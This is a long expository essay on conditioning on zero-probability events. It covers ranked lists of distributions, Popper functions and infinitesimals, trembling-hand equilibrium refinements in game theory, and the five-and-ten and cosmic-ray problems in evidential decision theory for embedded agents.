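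Ortoleva's agent weighs the evidence more sensibly here, but its answers are inconsistent with each other. If it learns only that the coin did not land on a face, it adopts μ1 and assigns the thin edge a probability of 1/8. Under the Popper axioms, narrowing the premise to "thin edge or marked location" cannot lower that probability, but this agent lowers it to zero.

Dominiak and colleagues prove that an updating rule follows a ranked list exactly when it is a conditional probability system. For a finite set of states, this is a Popper function in which every non-empty set can be a condition. The conditional probabilities determine the list. Its first distribution is the agent's unconditional one, and each later distribution is conditional on the states to which all earlier ones gave zero, until no states are left. A Popper function that divides probability 0.7 to 0.3 given an empty drawer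 therefore contains the same information as the robot's list.

Their agent uses only one distribution at a time, unlike the agent that Blume and colleagues describe. Until it finds the drawer empty, it does not care whether it has the locksmith's number. Its preferences satisfy the full Archimedean axiom, but it may choose weakly dominated acts. So an agent can have an answer ready for every premise without letting remote possibilities affect its present choices. It needs to use the later distributions as tie-breakers only if it also wants to avoid weakly dominated acts.

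### Where lists and Popper functions differ

Halpern gives a simple LPS, over two worlds w1 and w2, that no Popper function can match. The first distribution gives each world a probability of 1/2, and the second gives w1 a probability of 1. An agent with this LPS prefers a ticket that pays 1 in w1 to a ticket that pays 1 in w2, but prefers the w2 ticket if it pays even slightly more than 1.

A Popper function assigns w1 a single unconditional probability, p, and no value of p produces both preferences. If p is 1/2, the agent is indifferent between the two original tickets. If p is 0.51, it prefers the w1 ticket, but it still prefers that ticket when the other pays 1.01.

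The difference arises because the two distributions overlap at w1, which has positive probability in both. Blume and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a coin lands heads or tails in the first distribution and heads or on its edge in the second. Heads might appear in both because someone could have rigged the toss. We can remove the overlap by treating "heads from a rigged toss" as a separate state. But if nobody could ever tell the two kinds of heads apart, nobody could settle a bet between them, so the agent's choices would not reveal separate probabilities for them.

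Halpern shows that when the set of worlds is finite, Popper functions correspond one to one with lists whose distributions do not overlap. Wolfgang Spohn proved a version for infinite sets. It assumes countable additivity and allows some overlap, but each distribution must be concentrated on a set that all the earlier ones give probability zero.

Without countable additivity, the correspondence fails. In de Finetti's lottery over the whole numbers, each number in any finite set is equally likely given that set. A Popper function can represent this, but an LPS would need a distribution that gives every whole number the same positive probability. If that probability were more than 1/1000, the first thousand numbers would have probabilities totaling more than 1, and the same argument rules out any other positive value.

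The correspondence also requires that an agent that can suppose a narrow premise can also suppose any broader one. In Halpern's example, an agent answers questions only about pairs of four worlds, which we can think of as places where a key might be. The agent judges places 1 and 2 equally likely if the key is in one of them, and says the same of places 3 and 4. It also judges place 3 twice as likely as place 1, and place 2 twice as likely as place 4. No single answer looks wrong, and the answers satisfy the basic axioms because none of the premises contains another. But together they imply that place 2 is four times as likely as place 1, although the agent judged the two equally likely. No ranked list can produce these answers, and the conflict becomes visible only when someone asks about all four places at once.

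### Infinitesimal probabilities

We can also combine the whole list into one distribution. If ε is an infinitesimal, positive but smaller than every 1/n, the robot's list becomes roughly μ0 + εμ1, or exactly (1 − ε)μ0 + εμ1, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

- drawer: 1 − ε
- shelf: 0.7ε
- stolen: 0.3ε

The ratio formula now works when the drawer is empty. The probability of the shelf is then 0.7ε / ε = 0.7, because the infinitesimal cancels. A third distribution would have weight ε², which is infinitely smaller than ε.

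Halpern proves that, for a finite set of worlds, the resulting distribution ranks every bet exactly as the list does, whichever infinitesimal we choose. Hájek's objection that nobody can specify which infinitesimal they mean therefore often does not matter in the finite case. For infinite sets, infinitesimal probabilities can represent more than lists can. For example, they can give each number in the whole-number lottery a probability of ε.

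The choice of infinitesimal does matter for independence. Suppose two machines are each almost certain to be working, so each machine's list ranks "works" first and "fails" second. If at least one has failed, the two lists do not determine which, even if the failures are independent. If both failure probabilities are ε, the machines are equally likely to have failed. If they are ε and 5ε, the second is five times as likely to have failed, and if they are ε and ε², it is almost certainly the first that failed. Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, argues for infinitesimals because we should be able to work out the joint probabilities of independent events from their separate probabilities.

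*Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* describes the three approaches as "in a good sense interchangeable". It proves that every infinitesimal probability function of a certain kind is infinitely close to some Popper function, and vice versa, so anyone who trusts one approach has some reason to trust the others. Halpern is more cautious. Probabilities of 1/2 + ε and 1/2 are infinitely close, but an agent with the first prefers one of two tickets, while an agent with the second is indifferent. The approaches can be treated as equivalent for someone who only wants to know what to expect if the drawer is empty, since an infinitesimal difference in the answer is harmless there, but not for someone deciding between closely matched options.

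Spohn's ranking theory is a qualitative relative of these approaches that records only how exceptional each possibility is. Hammond describes it as a non-probabilistic way of representing non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, the drawer might have rank 0, and the shelf and theft rank 1. A robot that found the drawer empty would then conclude that the key was on the shelf or stolen, but would have no reason to think the shelf more likely.

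### Stakes that never count

In an LPS, no prize is large enough for a later distribution to outweigh an earlier one. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a die, where the first distribution covers the six faces, the second the twelve edges and the third the eight corners. One ticket pays v if the die lands on face 1, and another pays 1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The agent prefers the first ticket whenever v is above 1, however slightly, even if the payment for an edge is raised to a billion.

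A ranked list is a bad way to treat events that have a small but real probability. The nearly certain robot gave theft a probability of 0.0000008. If a theft would cost 10 million, the expected loss is 8, so that robot should be glad to pay 1 for full insurance. The robot with the ranked list would refuse to pay even a penny, which is a mistake if keys like this one really are stolen 8 times in 10 million.

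But this mistake concerns what the robot does before it opens the drawer. If μ1 had split the empty-drawer case 0.2 to 0.8, the two robots would have the same expectations once they found the drawer empty. A ranked list can therefore work well for answering conditional questions and still be terrible for making decisions about insurance.

A defender of ranked lists can reply that theft should have been in μ0, with its real probability. The later distributions are for possibilities that the agent is willing to ignore unless everything else is equal. Giving every state an ordinary positive probability would provide both advantages that Blume and colleagues want, but they consider it too restrictive for game theory, where a player may be certain what an opponent will do and still need to consider the alternatives. Many game theorists have accepted lexicographic beliefs, which Dekel, Friedenberg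 and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, call "a relatively standard tool".

The reply works when the agent knows which events belong in μ0. Often it doesn't, and its decisions depend heavily on which events it includes. A large enough loss will justify insurance against theft if theft has any positive probability in μ0, but no loss will if that probability is zero. Halpern describes a related discontinuity. Suppose the first of three outcomes has probability 1/3 − 1/n, the second has 1/3 − ε, where ε is infinitesimal, and the third has the rest. For every positive whole number n, the agent prefers a bet on the second outcome to the same bet on the first. But when the first outcome's probability is replaced by its limit, 1/3, the preference reverses.

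### Fallbacks that ordinary data cannot check

As long as the robot keeps finding the key in the drawer, it makes all its forecasts from μ0. Ordinary data therefore can't reveal a bad μ1, just as they can't reveal the bad part of Pruss's combined Popper function.

Ordinary observations can change μ1 even if the robot never sees an empty drawer, because conditioning applies to every distribution that gives the observation a positive probability. Suppose the robot hears of burglaries on its street. This doesn't change where μ0 places the key. But if μ1 gives such news a probability of 0.5 when the key has been stolen and 0.1 when it is on the shelf, the probability of theft given an empty drawer rises from 0.3 to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07), or about 0.68.

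This update doesn't test μ1, because it relies on the figures 0.5 and 0.1, which are part of μ1. How far we should trust the result depends on where those figures came from. If the robot's designers took them from police records of thefts from similar houses, the figures have some support, provided burglars behave the same way on this street. If training happened to produce them, the new answer is no more reliable than the old one.

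Dominiak and colleagues also propose a version in which the agent moves down the list whenever a distribution gives the evidence a probability at or below a small positive threshold. The agent then starts using later distributions before the evidence has completely ruled out the earlier ones, so it has more opportunities to discover that the later ones are wrong. However, it sometimes departs from Bayes' rule after events to which its first distribution gave positive probability.

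## Trembling-hand approaches in game theory

A ranked list of distributions records what an agent would believe after an event it had ruled out, but someone still has to choose the later ones. Game theorists could not leave that choice open, because the effect of threats and promises depends on events that everyone expects not to happen. For example, a shop that threatens newcomers with a price war may never have to start one. Newcomers decide whether to stay away based on what they think would happen if they ignored the threat.

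Suppose an entrant is deciding whether to open a second shop in a town. If it does, the incumbent can share the market or start a price war. The payoffs below come from an example in van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002).

| | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 3 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 3 | 1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own plan. In one equilibrium of this game, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares. In another, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. Planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff, since entry has probability zero and the incumbent gets 3 whatever it plans. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get 1 for sharing and 0 for fighting, so it would share instead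 of carrying out the threat that this equilibrium depends on.

Game theorists call a situation off-path if it never arises when everyone follows the equilibrium. Hammond points out that someone deciding alone can ignore a zero-probability branch of events and work out what to do only if it happens. A player in a game can't do this. If a potential entrant stays out only because it expects a fight, entry has probability zero, but the entrant has to predict what would follow entry before it can decide to stay out.

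### Perfect equilibrium

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, proposed a solution because an earlier one ruled out too few equilibria. The earlier one, now called subgame perfection, requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that can stand alone as a smaller game. This rules out the price war, because the incumbent's reply to entry is such a part. But when players can't see everything that has happened, few parts of a game stand alone, so the requirement rules out very little.

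The 1975 solution makes sure that no situation has probability zero:

1. Whenever a player has to choose, there is a small probability ε of a mistake. A mistake can lead to any available action, each with some positive probability, and mistakes at different points are independent. If a player intends an action with probability s, and a mistake leads to it with probability m, the player takes it with probability (1 − ε)s + εm.
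2. In an equilibrium of this perturbed game, every player intends the best available action, taking everyone's mistakes into account. The ratio formula now works in every situation.
3. The mistake probabilities then shrink to zero. If equilibria of the perturbed games approach a particular set of plans, those plans are a perfect equilibrium.

Suppose the entrant intends to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. The incumbent's expected payoff is 3(1 − ε) if it plans to fight and 3(1 − ε) + ε if it plans to share. Sharing is better by ε, however small ε is, so the incumbent plans to share and fights only by mistake, with some small probability δ. Entering then gives the entrant 3(1 − δ), which is more than the 1 it gets by staying out. This rules out the equilibrium in which the threat of a fight keeps the entrant out, and leaves only the one in which the entrant enters and the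 incumbent shares.

Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided players never forget what they knew or did. The tremble, a small chance that a player makes a mistake, is assumed only to give the incumbent a reason to care how it would respond if a rival entered. The argument doesn't require real shopkeepers to make such mistakes.

### Different trembles, different answers

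In the shop game, any tremble gives the same result, because sharing is the better reply to entry however entry came about. The robot that is certain the key is in the drawer is in a harder position. As with infinitesimals, trembles of 0.7ε for the shelf and 0.3ε for theft make the robot divide its belief 0.7 to 0.3 if the drawer is empty. But if we give the shelf a probability of ε and theft ε², the probability of the shelf is

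ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε)

which approaches 1. The robot is then certain that the key is on the shelf. If we exchange the two, it is certain of theft. In all three cases the probability of the drawer approaches 1, so nothing in the robot's original belief favours one tremble over another.

*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) makes such conditional beliefs an explicit part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium specifies a plan for each player and what that player would believe at every point where they might have to choose, including off-path points. It must meet two conditions. Sequential rationality requires each plan to be best from every such point onwards, given the beliefs there. Consistency requires the beliefs to be the limit of those the ratio formula gives along some sequence of trembles that give every action positive probability and shrink to zero.

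Since one suitable sequence is enough, consistency allows the robot any split between shelf and theft. It is more restrictive when several people act independently. Suppose two workers are each certain to lock a door, and an alarm shows that at least one door is open. If the workers forget with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, the probability that both doors are open is

ε₁ε₂ / (ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂)

This approaches zero no matter how the two probabilities shrink. A consistent belief can therefore assign any probability to either worker alone having forgotten, but it must assign zero to both having forgotten. That relies on the strong assumption that the workers' mistakes are independent. The engineer with three dead pumps suspected a shared weakness because independent failures were so improbable. The workers' mistakes might also have a shared cause, such as a fire drill that made both forget.

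Perfect equilibrium is slightly stricter than sequential equilibrium because it requires plans to be best while the trembles are still present, not only in the limit as they vanish. Suppose two people each decide whether to press a button, and both get 1 if both press and 0 otherwise. "Nobody presses" is a sequential equilibrium, since pressing alone also yields 0. It isn't perfect, because any chance that the other person presses by mistake makes pressing better. Such ties are unusual, and for almost all payoffs the two concepts agree, according to van Damme.

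### Costlier mistakes

The choice of trembles can decide a game. Suppose the entrant can enter well prepared or unprepared, and the incumbent sees that it has entered but not how well it prepared. In this version of another of van Damme's examples, the entrant's payoff comes first:

| | Incumbent shares | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter prepared | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
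| Enter unprepared | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

After entry, the incumbent's payoff from sharing is 1, and its expected payoff from fighting is twice the probability that the entrant is unprepared. It should fight if that probability is above 1/2. If the entrant mistakenly enters prepared with probability 0.3ε and unprepared with probability 0.7ε, the incumbent fights entry and the entrant chooses to stay out. These strategies form both a perfect and a sequential equilibrium. If the two probabilities were swapped, the incumbent would share, and the entrant would do better to enter.

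Roger Myerson proposed proper equilibrium in 1978 to exclude trembles like the first pair. If one action would give a player less than another, its probability must be at most ε times that of the better one. As ε shrinks to zero, worse mistakes become infinitely rarer than less serious ones. Prepared entry is better for the entrant than unprepared entry whether the incumbent shares or fights, so an incumbent that sees an entrant must become certain that it is prepared. The incumbent then shares, and the entrant enters prepared and gets 3.

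Proper equilibrium also depends less on how we describe a game. If the entrant first decides whether to enter and then whether to prepare, the second decision and the incumbent's reply form a smaller game that stands alone. Subgame perfection is then enough to remove the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out, although nothing important about the situation has changed. A proper equilibrium of the table produces the outcome of a sequential equilibrium in every game tree that reduces to that table.

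It is reasonable to expect people to take more care to avoid larger losses, but less reasonable to treat a mistake that lowers a player's payoff by 1.01 as infinitely rarer than one that lowers it by 1.00. John Harsanyi and Selten considered making all mistakes equally likely instead, but this would leave the incumbent indifferent between sharing and fighting.

### Trembles as ranked distributions

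*Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) shows that trembles and ranked lists of distributions are interchangeable in finite games. To turn a list of two distributions into a tremble, we mix them as we did with an infinitesimal, but use an ordinary small number r and let it shrink to zero. If r is small enough, the mixture ranks any finite set of options as the list does. Conversely, every sequence of trembles has a subsequence that we can write as such a mixture, possibly with more than two distributions.

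The researchers then give each player a ranked list about what the others will do. The first distribution has to match the others' actual plans, and every action that it treats as possible has to be best for the player who takes it, given that player's own list. Without further conditions, these are just the Nash equilibria. In a game with two players, they prove that:

- An equilibrium is perfect exactly when some lists support it in which every action has positive probability somewhere.
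- It is proper exactly when the lists also respect preferences, which means that if one action is better for a player than another, the opponent's list must reach the better action first.

The incumbent's first distribution assigns probability 1 to the entrant staying out. The equilibrium in which the incumbent fights requires its second distribution to assign unprepared entry a probability of at least 1/2. Respecting preferences rules this out, because prepared entry must appear earlier in the list of distributions than unprepared entry.

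With more than two players, perfect and proper equilibrium also require that all players share the same beliefs about any other player and that mistakes be independent in a strong sense. Blume and colleagues doubt that this strong independence is fully compelling as a principle of decision-making.

Trembles contain the same information as a list of fallback beliefs, so they don't justify a particular fallback belief any better than the list does. Proper equilibrium makes some progress by deriving part of the fallback belief from the other player's incentives. But it relies on a theory about why people depart from their plans, and that theory may be wrong.

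### When a surprising move is deliberate

In trembling-hand models, an unexpected move is a slip that has no bearing on what the player will do next. In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued that players should first look for a rational explanation of the move, an idea called forward induction.

Van Damme illustrates it with a game like the following. Ana can take a sure payoff of 2, leaving Ben with nothing, or spend the evening with Ben. If she joins him, each chooses a concert or a film without knowing the other's choice. If both choose the concert, Ana gets 3 and Ben 1. If both choose the film, Ana gets 1 and Ben 3. If their choices differ, both get nothing.

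In one equilibrium, Ana takes the 2 because she and Ben would otherwise both choose the film. If she turns it down, Ben assumes that she did so by mistake and will now go to the film as planned. But a rational Ana would not give up 2 to go to the film, where she gets at most 1. She would join only to go to the concert, so Ben should expect her there and go too. If Ana foresees this, she will turn down the 2 and get 3.

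The equilibrium in which she takes the 2 is nevertheless perfect, and even proper. If Ben is going to the film, joining him gives Ana 1 if she chooses the film and 0 if she chooses the concert. Under proper equilibrium, Ben can therefore treat the film as a far more likely mistake than the concert, while forward induction implies the opposite.

*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, 1987) applies similar reasoning to games in which one player's action can reveal private information. In its best-known example, a stranger is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp with probability 0.1. The stranger has beer or quiche for breakfast, and an onlooker then decides whether to start a fight. Surly strangers prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche. The preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the stranger, and avoiding a fight is worth 2. The onlooker wants to fight only if the stranger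 is more likely a wimp than surly.

In one equilibrium, everyone eats quiche because the onlooker would fight a beer drinker. Beer then has probability zero, so the onlooker can believe that anyone drinking it is probably a wimp. But a wimp already gets the highest possible payoff, 3, and would lose by switching to beer. A surly stranger gets 2 and could get 3 by switching. Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion therefore requires the onlooker to conclude that a beer drinker is surly. The onlooker then has no reason to fight, so surly strangers switch to beer. With trembles, the quiche equilibrium survives only if wimps order beer by mistake at least nine times as often as surly strangers do.

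Forward induction has weaknesses too, since Ana may really have slipped. How seriously Ben should take that possibility depends on how common slips are compared with clever plans, which the payoffs don't show.

Another reply is the "Stiglitz critique". According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Cho and Kreps imagined a deviating player making a speech. A surly stranger, for example, could point out that a wimp would gain nothing by drinking beer. The critique is that if this speech works, every surly stranger will make it, so anyone who doesn't must be a wimp. Wimps then have to make the same speech, and it no longer proves that the speaker is surly. This doesn't rescue the quiche equilibrium, because if everyone drinks beer, 90 percent of beer drinkers are surly and the onlooker still won't fight. But in other games, the deviation may stop being worthwhile once everyone copies it.

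Forward induction can also lead to conclusions that are hard to believe. Suppose Ana no longer has the sure 2, but can publicly burn 1 unit of her own payoff before she and Ben choose. Burning it and going to the film would leave her with at most 0, so burning would signal that she plans to go to the concert, which would give her 2. If she doesn't burn it, she must expect more than 2, which she can get only at the concert. So Ben should go to the concert because Ana didn't burn anything. Van Damme reports this as the only outcome that survives Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements, but few real people would reason this way.

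Kohlberg and Mertens also tried to remove the dependence on particular trembles. Their solution is a stable set of equilibria, meaning that for every small tremble the perturbed game has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. A single equilibrium often can't satisfy this, so the solution may leave off-path behaviour open. Van Damme gives an example in which one player can take a payoff of 2 or enter a contest that pays at most 1. Entering is therefore irrational, and the opponent's best reply depends on how the first player is irrational. Van Damme suggests that a theorist who has no model of irrationality can leave the reply unspecified. The theorist can still predict that the first player will take the 2, but an opponent in the contest has to choose a reply.

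### Relying on rationality after an irrational move

Backward induction solves a game from its last move to its first. It leads to a puzzle in a game that van Damme adapts from Philip Reny:

1. Player 1 can take 1 and end the game, or leave it.
2. Player 2 can then take 2 and end the game, or leave it.
3. Player 1 can then take 4, leaving player 2 with nothing, or leave it, in which case each gets 3.

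At the last step, player 1 would take the 4. Player 2 should therefore take the 2, and player 1 should take the 1 immediately. But player 2 gets to move only if player 1 has left the 1, which a rational player would never do according to this reasoning. Why should player 2 still rely on player 1 to be rational at the last step?

If player 2 thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that player 1 will also leave the 4, player 2 should leave the 2. If player 1 thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that player 2 will leave the 2, leaving the 1 and later taking the 4 is worth more on average than taking the 1. So leaving the 1, which seemed irrational, may have been rational.

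Selten's trembles avoid the puzzle by assuming that player 1's unexpected move was "momentary insanity" and so is no evidence about play at the last step. Reny argues instead that common knowledge of rationality cannot survive such a move, so a theory that assumes it throughout the game contradicts itself. Robert Aumann disagreed, and proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality does imply backward induction when players observe every move.

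The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the two kinds of supposition. Aumann's theorem concerns what rational players would do at each point, including points the game never reaches, with their knowledge held fixed. This resembles subjunctive supposition. Reny asks what player 2 would believe on learning that player 1 had left the 1. This is conditioning, which treats the move as evidence about player 1. Stalnaker, in later work on games, argued that believing everyone to be rational doesn't determine how a player would revise that belief after a surprise. The economist Holt builds such revision into a model of games. With enough mutual knowledge of rationality, the model leads to sequential equilibrium and favours equilibria that satisfy forward induction, but without it, outcomes that are not Nash equilibria are also possible.

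Some economists responded to a similar puzzle by giving the surprising move a cause. Suppose the incumbent from the first example has shops in many towns and faces a new entrant in each. Backward induction predicts that it will share every time, although most of us would expect it to fight early entrants to deter later ones. Van Damme describes models from 1982 in which entrants assign a tiny probability to the incumbent preferring to fight. While many towns remain, even an ordinary incumbent will then fight so that entrants continue to think it might prefer fighting, and they stay out. The surprising move now has an explanation with a positive prior, like the shared weakness in the pump example, so entrants can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs when they see it.

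### False beliefs that play never corrects

In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium, which describes players who learn only from what occurs in play. Van Damme explains that these players must have correct beliefs about actions in situations that arise, but their beliefs about off-path situations, which don't arise, may be false and may differ from one another's.

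Suppose the incumbent in the first shop game would share the market, but the entrant is convinced that the incumbent would fight. The entrant stays out and gets 1, as it expected. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant could get 3 by entering. But however many times they play, neither player will observe anything that contradicts its predictions.

With three players, mistaken beliefs about how someone would respond to a move that is never made can support an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces. Suppose two partners each get 1 a year from a contract. If either breaks it, an arbitrator awards 3 to one partner and nothing to the other, without knowing who broke it. Each partner keeps the contract because each expects the arbitrator to favour the other. They can't both be right, because a partner is willing to keep the contract only if their own chance of winning is at most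 1/3, and the two chances must add up to 1. They won't discover their disagreement as long as both keep the contract.

Experiments can correct such beliefs if players are patient enough. Suppose the entrant thinks there is a 0.1 probability that the incumbent would share, and that the incumbent would respond the same way every time. Entering once has an expected payoff of 0.3, which is 0.7 less than the payoff of 1 from staying out. But if the incumbent shares, the entrant gains an extra 2 in every later round, so the expected gain is 0.2 per later round. The experiment is worthwhile if at least four more rounds will follow. If the entrant thought the probability of sharing was one in a million, it would need about 500,000 more rounds, and if it thought the probability was zero, no number of rounds would be enough.

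*Payoff information and learning in signaling games* (2019) studies players who experiment for this reason. They don't know how their opponents usually behave, but assume that opponents only choose responses that could be worthwhile. All equilibria that can emerge in the long run satisfy Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion. In the breakfast example, surly strangers have more to gain from trying beer, so they try it more often, and onlookers learn that beer drinkers are usually surly. The players' reasons for trying unexpected actions determine the relative frequency of those actions, so a theorist doesn't have to choose it. But this works only for actions that someone considers worth trying.

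## Actions the agent is almost certain not to take

An agent has to evaluate actions it will never take, because it uses those evaluations to choose something else. Evidential decision theory, as Richard Jeffrey formulated it, evaluates each action by conditioning on it. The theory multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. But if the agent is certain it won't take an action, that action has probability zero, and the ratio formula for conditional probability gives 0/0.

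Pruss (2026), in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, considers a perfectly rational agent that will receive $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. Before the toss, the agent can leave the coin fair or load it so that tails has a probability of 3/4.

Fair: 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 1 = 3

Loaded: 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2

The agent leaves the coin fair. But if it is certain to do so, loading the coin has probability zero, and the probabilities of heads and tails given loading are undefined. Without those probabilities, the agent has no reason to leave the coin alone, so it might load it. Loading then has a positive probability, so the conditional probabilities are defined, the agent can calculate with them again, and it again leaves the coin fair.

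Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, is not fully satisfied with the suggestion that real agents, being imperfect, may always have some chance of choosing badly. Someone offered a donut or a year of torture may have no chance of choosing the torture, yet choosing the donut is surely rational. Good's theorem, which says roughly that a rational agent can expect to choose at least as well with more information, is also usually understood to be about agents that never choose badly.

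Another response, which Levi (2007) defends in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, is that agents have no probabilities for actions they are still deciding about. Levi argues that an agent certain that it will choose rationally would regard only the best options as possible, which would leave the rules of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that an agent can be certain it will choose the best option before it knows which option that is. This seems right, but it doesn't help an agent that already knows which option is best. Levi's view doesn't make the ratio formula usable either, since we can't divide by a missing probability any more than by zero.

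### Five dollars or ten

An undefined value does more harm if the agent's software returns a number anyway than if the agent notices the problem and stops. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program whose world model predicts that it will take the $5. It correctly values taking the $5 at 5. Taking the $10 has probability zero, so its value is arbitrary, and the software might return 0. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5, as predicted.

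The agent never takes the $10, so it never observes anything that contradicts the value of 0 its model gives to taking it. If the model had instead given the $5 an arbitrary low value and predicted that the agent would take the $10, that prediction would have come true too. Both models predict the agent's behaviour perfectly, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the better one.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a version that uses proofs instead of probabilities. The agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0".

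1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets 5. The second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement with a false premise as true.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this too.
4. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S.

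S is therefore provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. More time to think hurts the agent, because it would have taken the $10 by default if it had run out of time. The agent could instead act on the first proof it finds that settles both values. In a world this simple, the genuine proof is short, so the agent would take the $10. In a more complicated world, the genuine proof is longer, while the spurious proof is at most only slightly longer.

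People rarely have this problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone choosing between $5 and $10 may imagine taking the $5, reach an absurd conclusion such as "I'd have to be blind", and still take the $10. Absurd predictions about an action matter only when that action is the better one.

### Exploration and the cosmic ray

The obvious remedy is to give every action a positive probability. With epsilon-exploration, the agent occasionally takes an action other than the one it prefers. This solves the probabilistic five-and-ten problem even if the agent explores only once in a billion decisions, because every time it takes the $10, it gets 10.

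Conditioning on taking the $10 works because taking it is not evidence of anything else that matters. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays have damaged it. Conditional on taking that action, the agent expects to be damaged and to pay a large sum for a reset, so it may rank the action below a worse one. The conditional probabilities are all defined, but they reflect correlations that are irrelevant to the choice.

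In Demski and Garrabrant's version, an agent almost always takes the left path, but a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right. Suppose that going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 10 if the agent is working properly. If it is broken, going right is worth −1,000, because of everything else a broken agent will do. A malfunction sends it right with probability one in a million. The value it assigns to going right depends on how often it also goes right to explore:

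| Probability of exploring right | Probability of malfunction, given right | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.999 | −999 |
| One in a million | 0.5 | −495 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.001 | 9 |

With exploration at one in a billion, the agent is really calculating the value of going right while broken, so it goes left and loses 5 every time. Its probabilities are correct, since it is broken 999 of every 1,000 times it goes right, but that is true only because it avoids the right path when it is working. If it expected to go right, doing so would be almost no evidence of damage. It would then value the right path at just under 10 and take it.

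If the agent checks its circuits before choosing, but the check misses one malfunction in a thousand, the chance of an undetected malfunction is one in a billion, the same as the chance of exploration. The value of going right is still −495. A cosmic ray could also damage the part that does the checking.

More frequent exploration works here. The agent will choose the right path once it explores that path more than about once in 5,000 decisions, roughly 200 times as often as it malfunctions. But the same policy would also make it explore terrible actions. If jumping off a bridge means a loss of 1,000,000, trying it once in 5,000 decisions means an average loss of 200 per decision, and an agent that can't survive the fall will learn nothing from it. We could exempt dangerous actions, but the agent would then need to know which ones are dangerous without trying them.

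Exploration can also mislead the agent about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and ignore the results when making ordinary choices. But an unpredictable action may have different consequences from the same action taken routinely. They imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee a random theft, or might not think a single anomaly worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable when the agent explores it. But the interviewer would not hire an agent whose code made it steal whenever stealing looked profitable.

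### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor's post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* keeps evidential decision theory but removes the need to explore. It starts from the fact that the bad solution to the five-and-ten problem is extremely unstable, because the agent's estimates become correct as soon as it assigns any positive probability to taking the $10.

A conditional oracle is a hypothetical device that compares conditional probabilities. The agent uses it to compare the probability of success given each of two actions, then takes the action it indicates. The oracle may answer at random, and its answers must be accurate about programs that consult it. Accuracy alone doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, because any answer about a zero-probability action counts as accurate.

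Taylor therefore adds a requirement about limits, similar to the one that trembles impose in game theory. The requirement uses nearby situations in which every possible set of answers has positive probability, so the agent sometimes takes each bill. If success means getting $10, it has probability 1 given that the agent takes the $10 and 0 given that it takes the $5, so an accurate oracle must favour the $10. This remains true however small the probability of taking the $10 becomes, and the requirement extends the answer to the limit, where the agent always takes the $10. Taylor proves that an oracle meeting the requirement always exists for a finite set of programs.

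The limit gives the agent a value for every action, but the value can still be absurd. Taylor's agent handles three or more actions by splitting the decision into steps, and Taylor acknowledges in the post that this sometimes fails. Suppose the first step can stop, for a payoff of 0, or pass control to a second step that chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. The same oracle answers for both steps, so their rare deviations can be correlated. If the first step stops in nine-tenths of the nearby cases where the second would choose 1, choosing 1 has an expected payoff of only 0.1. The second step therefore chooses 1/2, even though the first step never stops in the limit.

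Conditional oracles don't solve the cosmic ray problem either. If malfunctions send the agent right one time in a million, the probability of going right stays positive as exploration shrinks to zero, and in the limit the agent goes right only when it malfunctions.

### Popper functions over actions

A Popper function could give heads a probability of 1/4 given that the coin is loaded, even if the agent is certain not to load it. Pruss considers this solution but worries about the complications it brings. Hájek, who has long argued that conditional probability is the basic notion, would prefer to formulate evidential decision theory this way.

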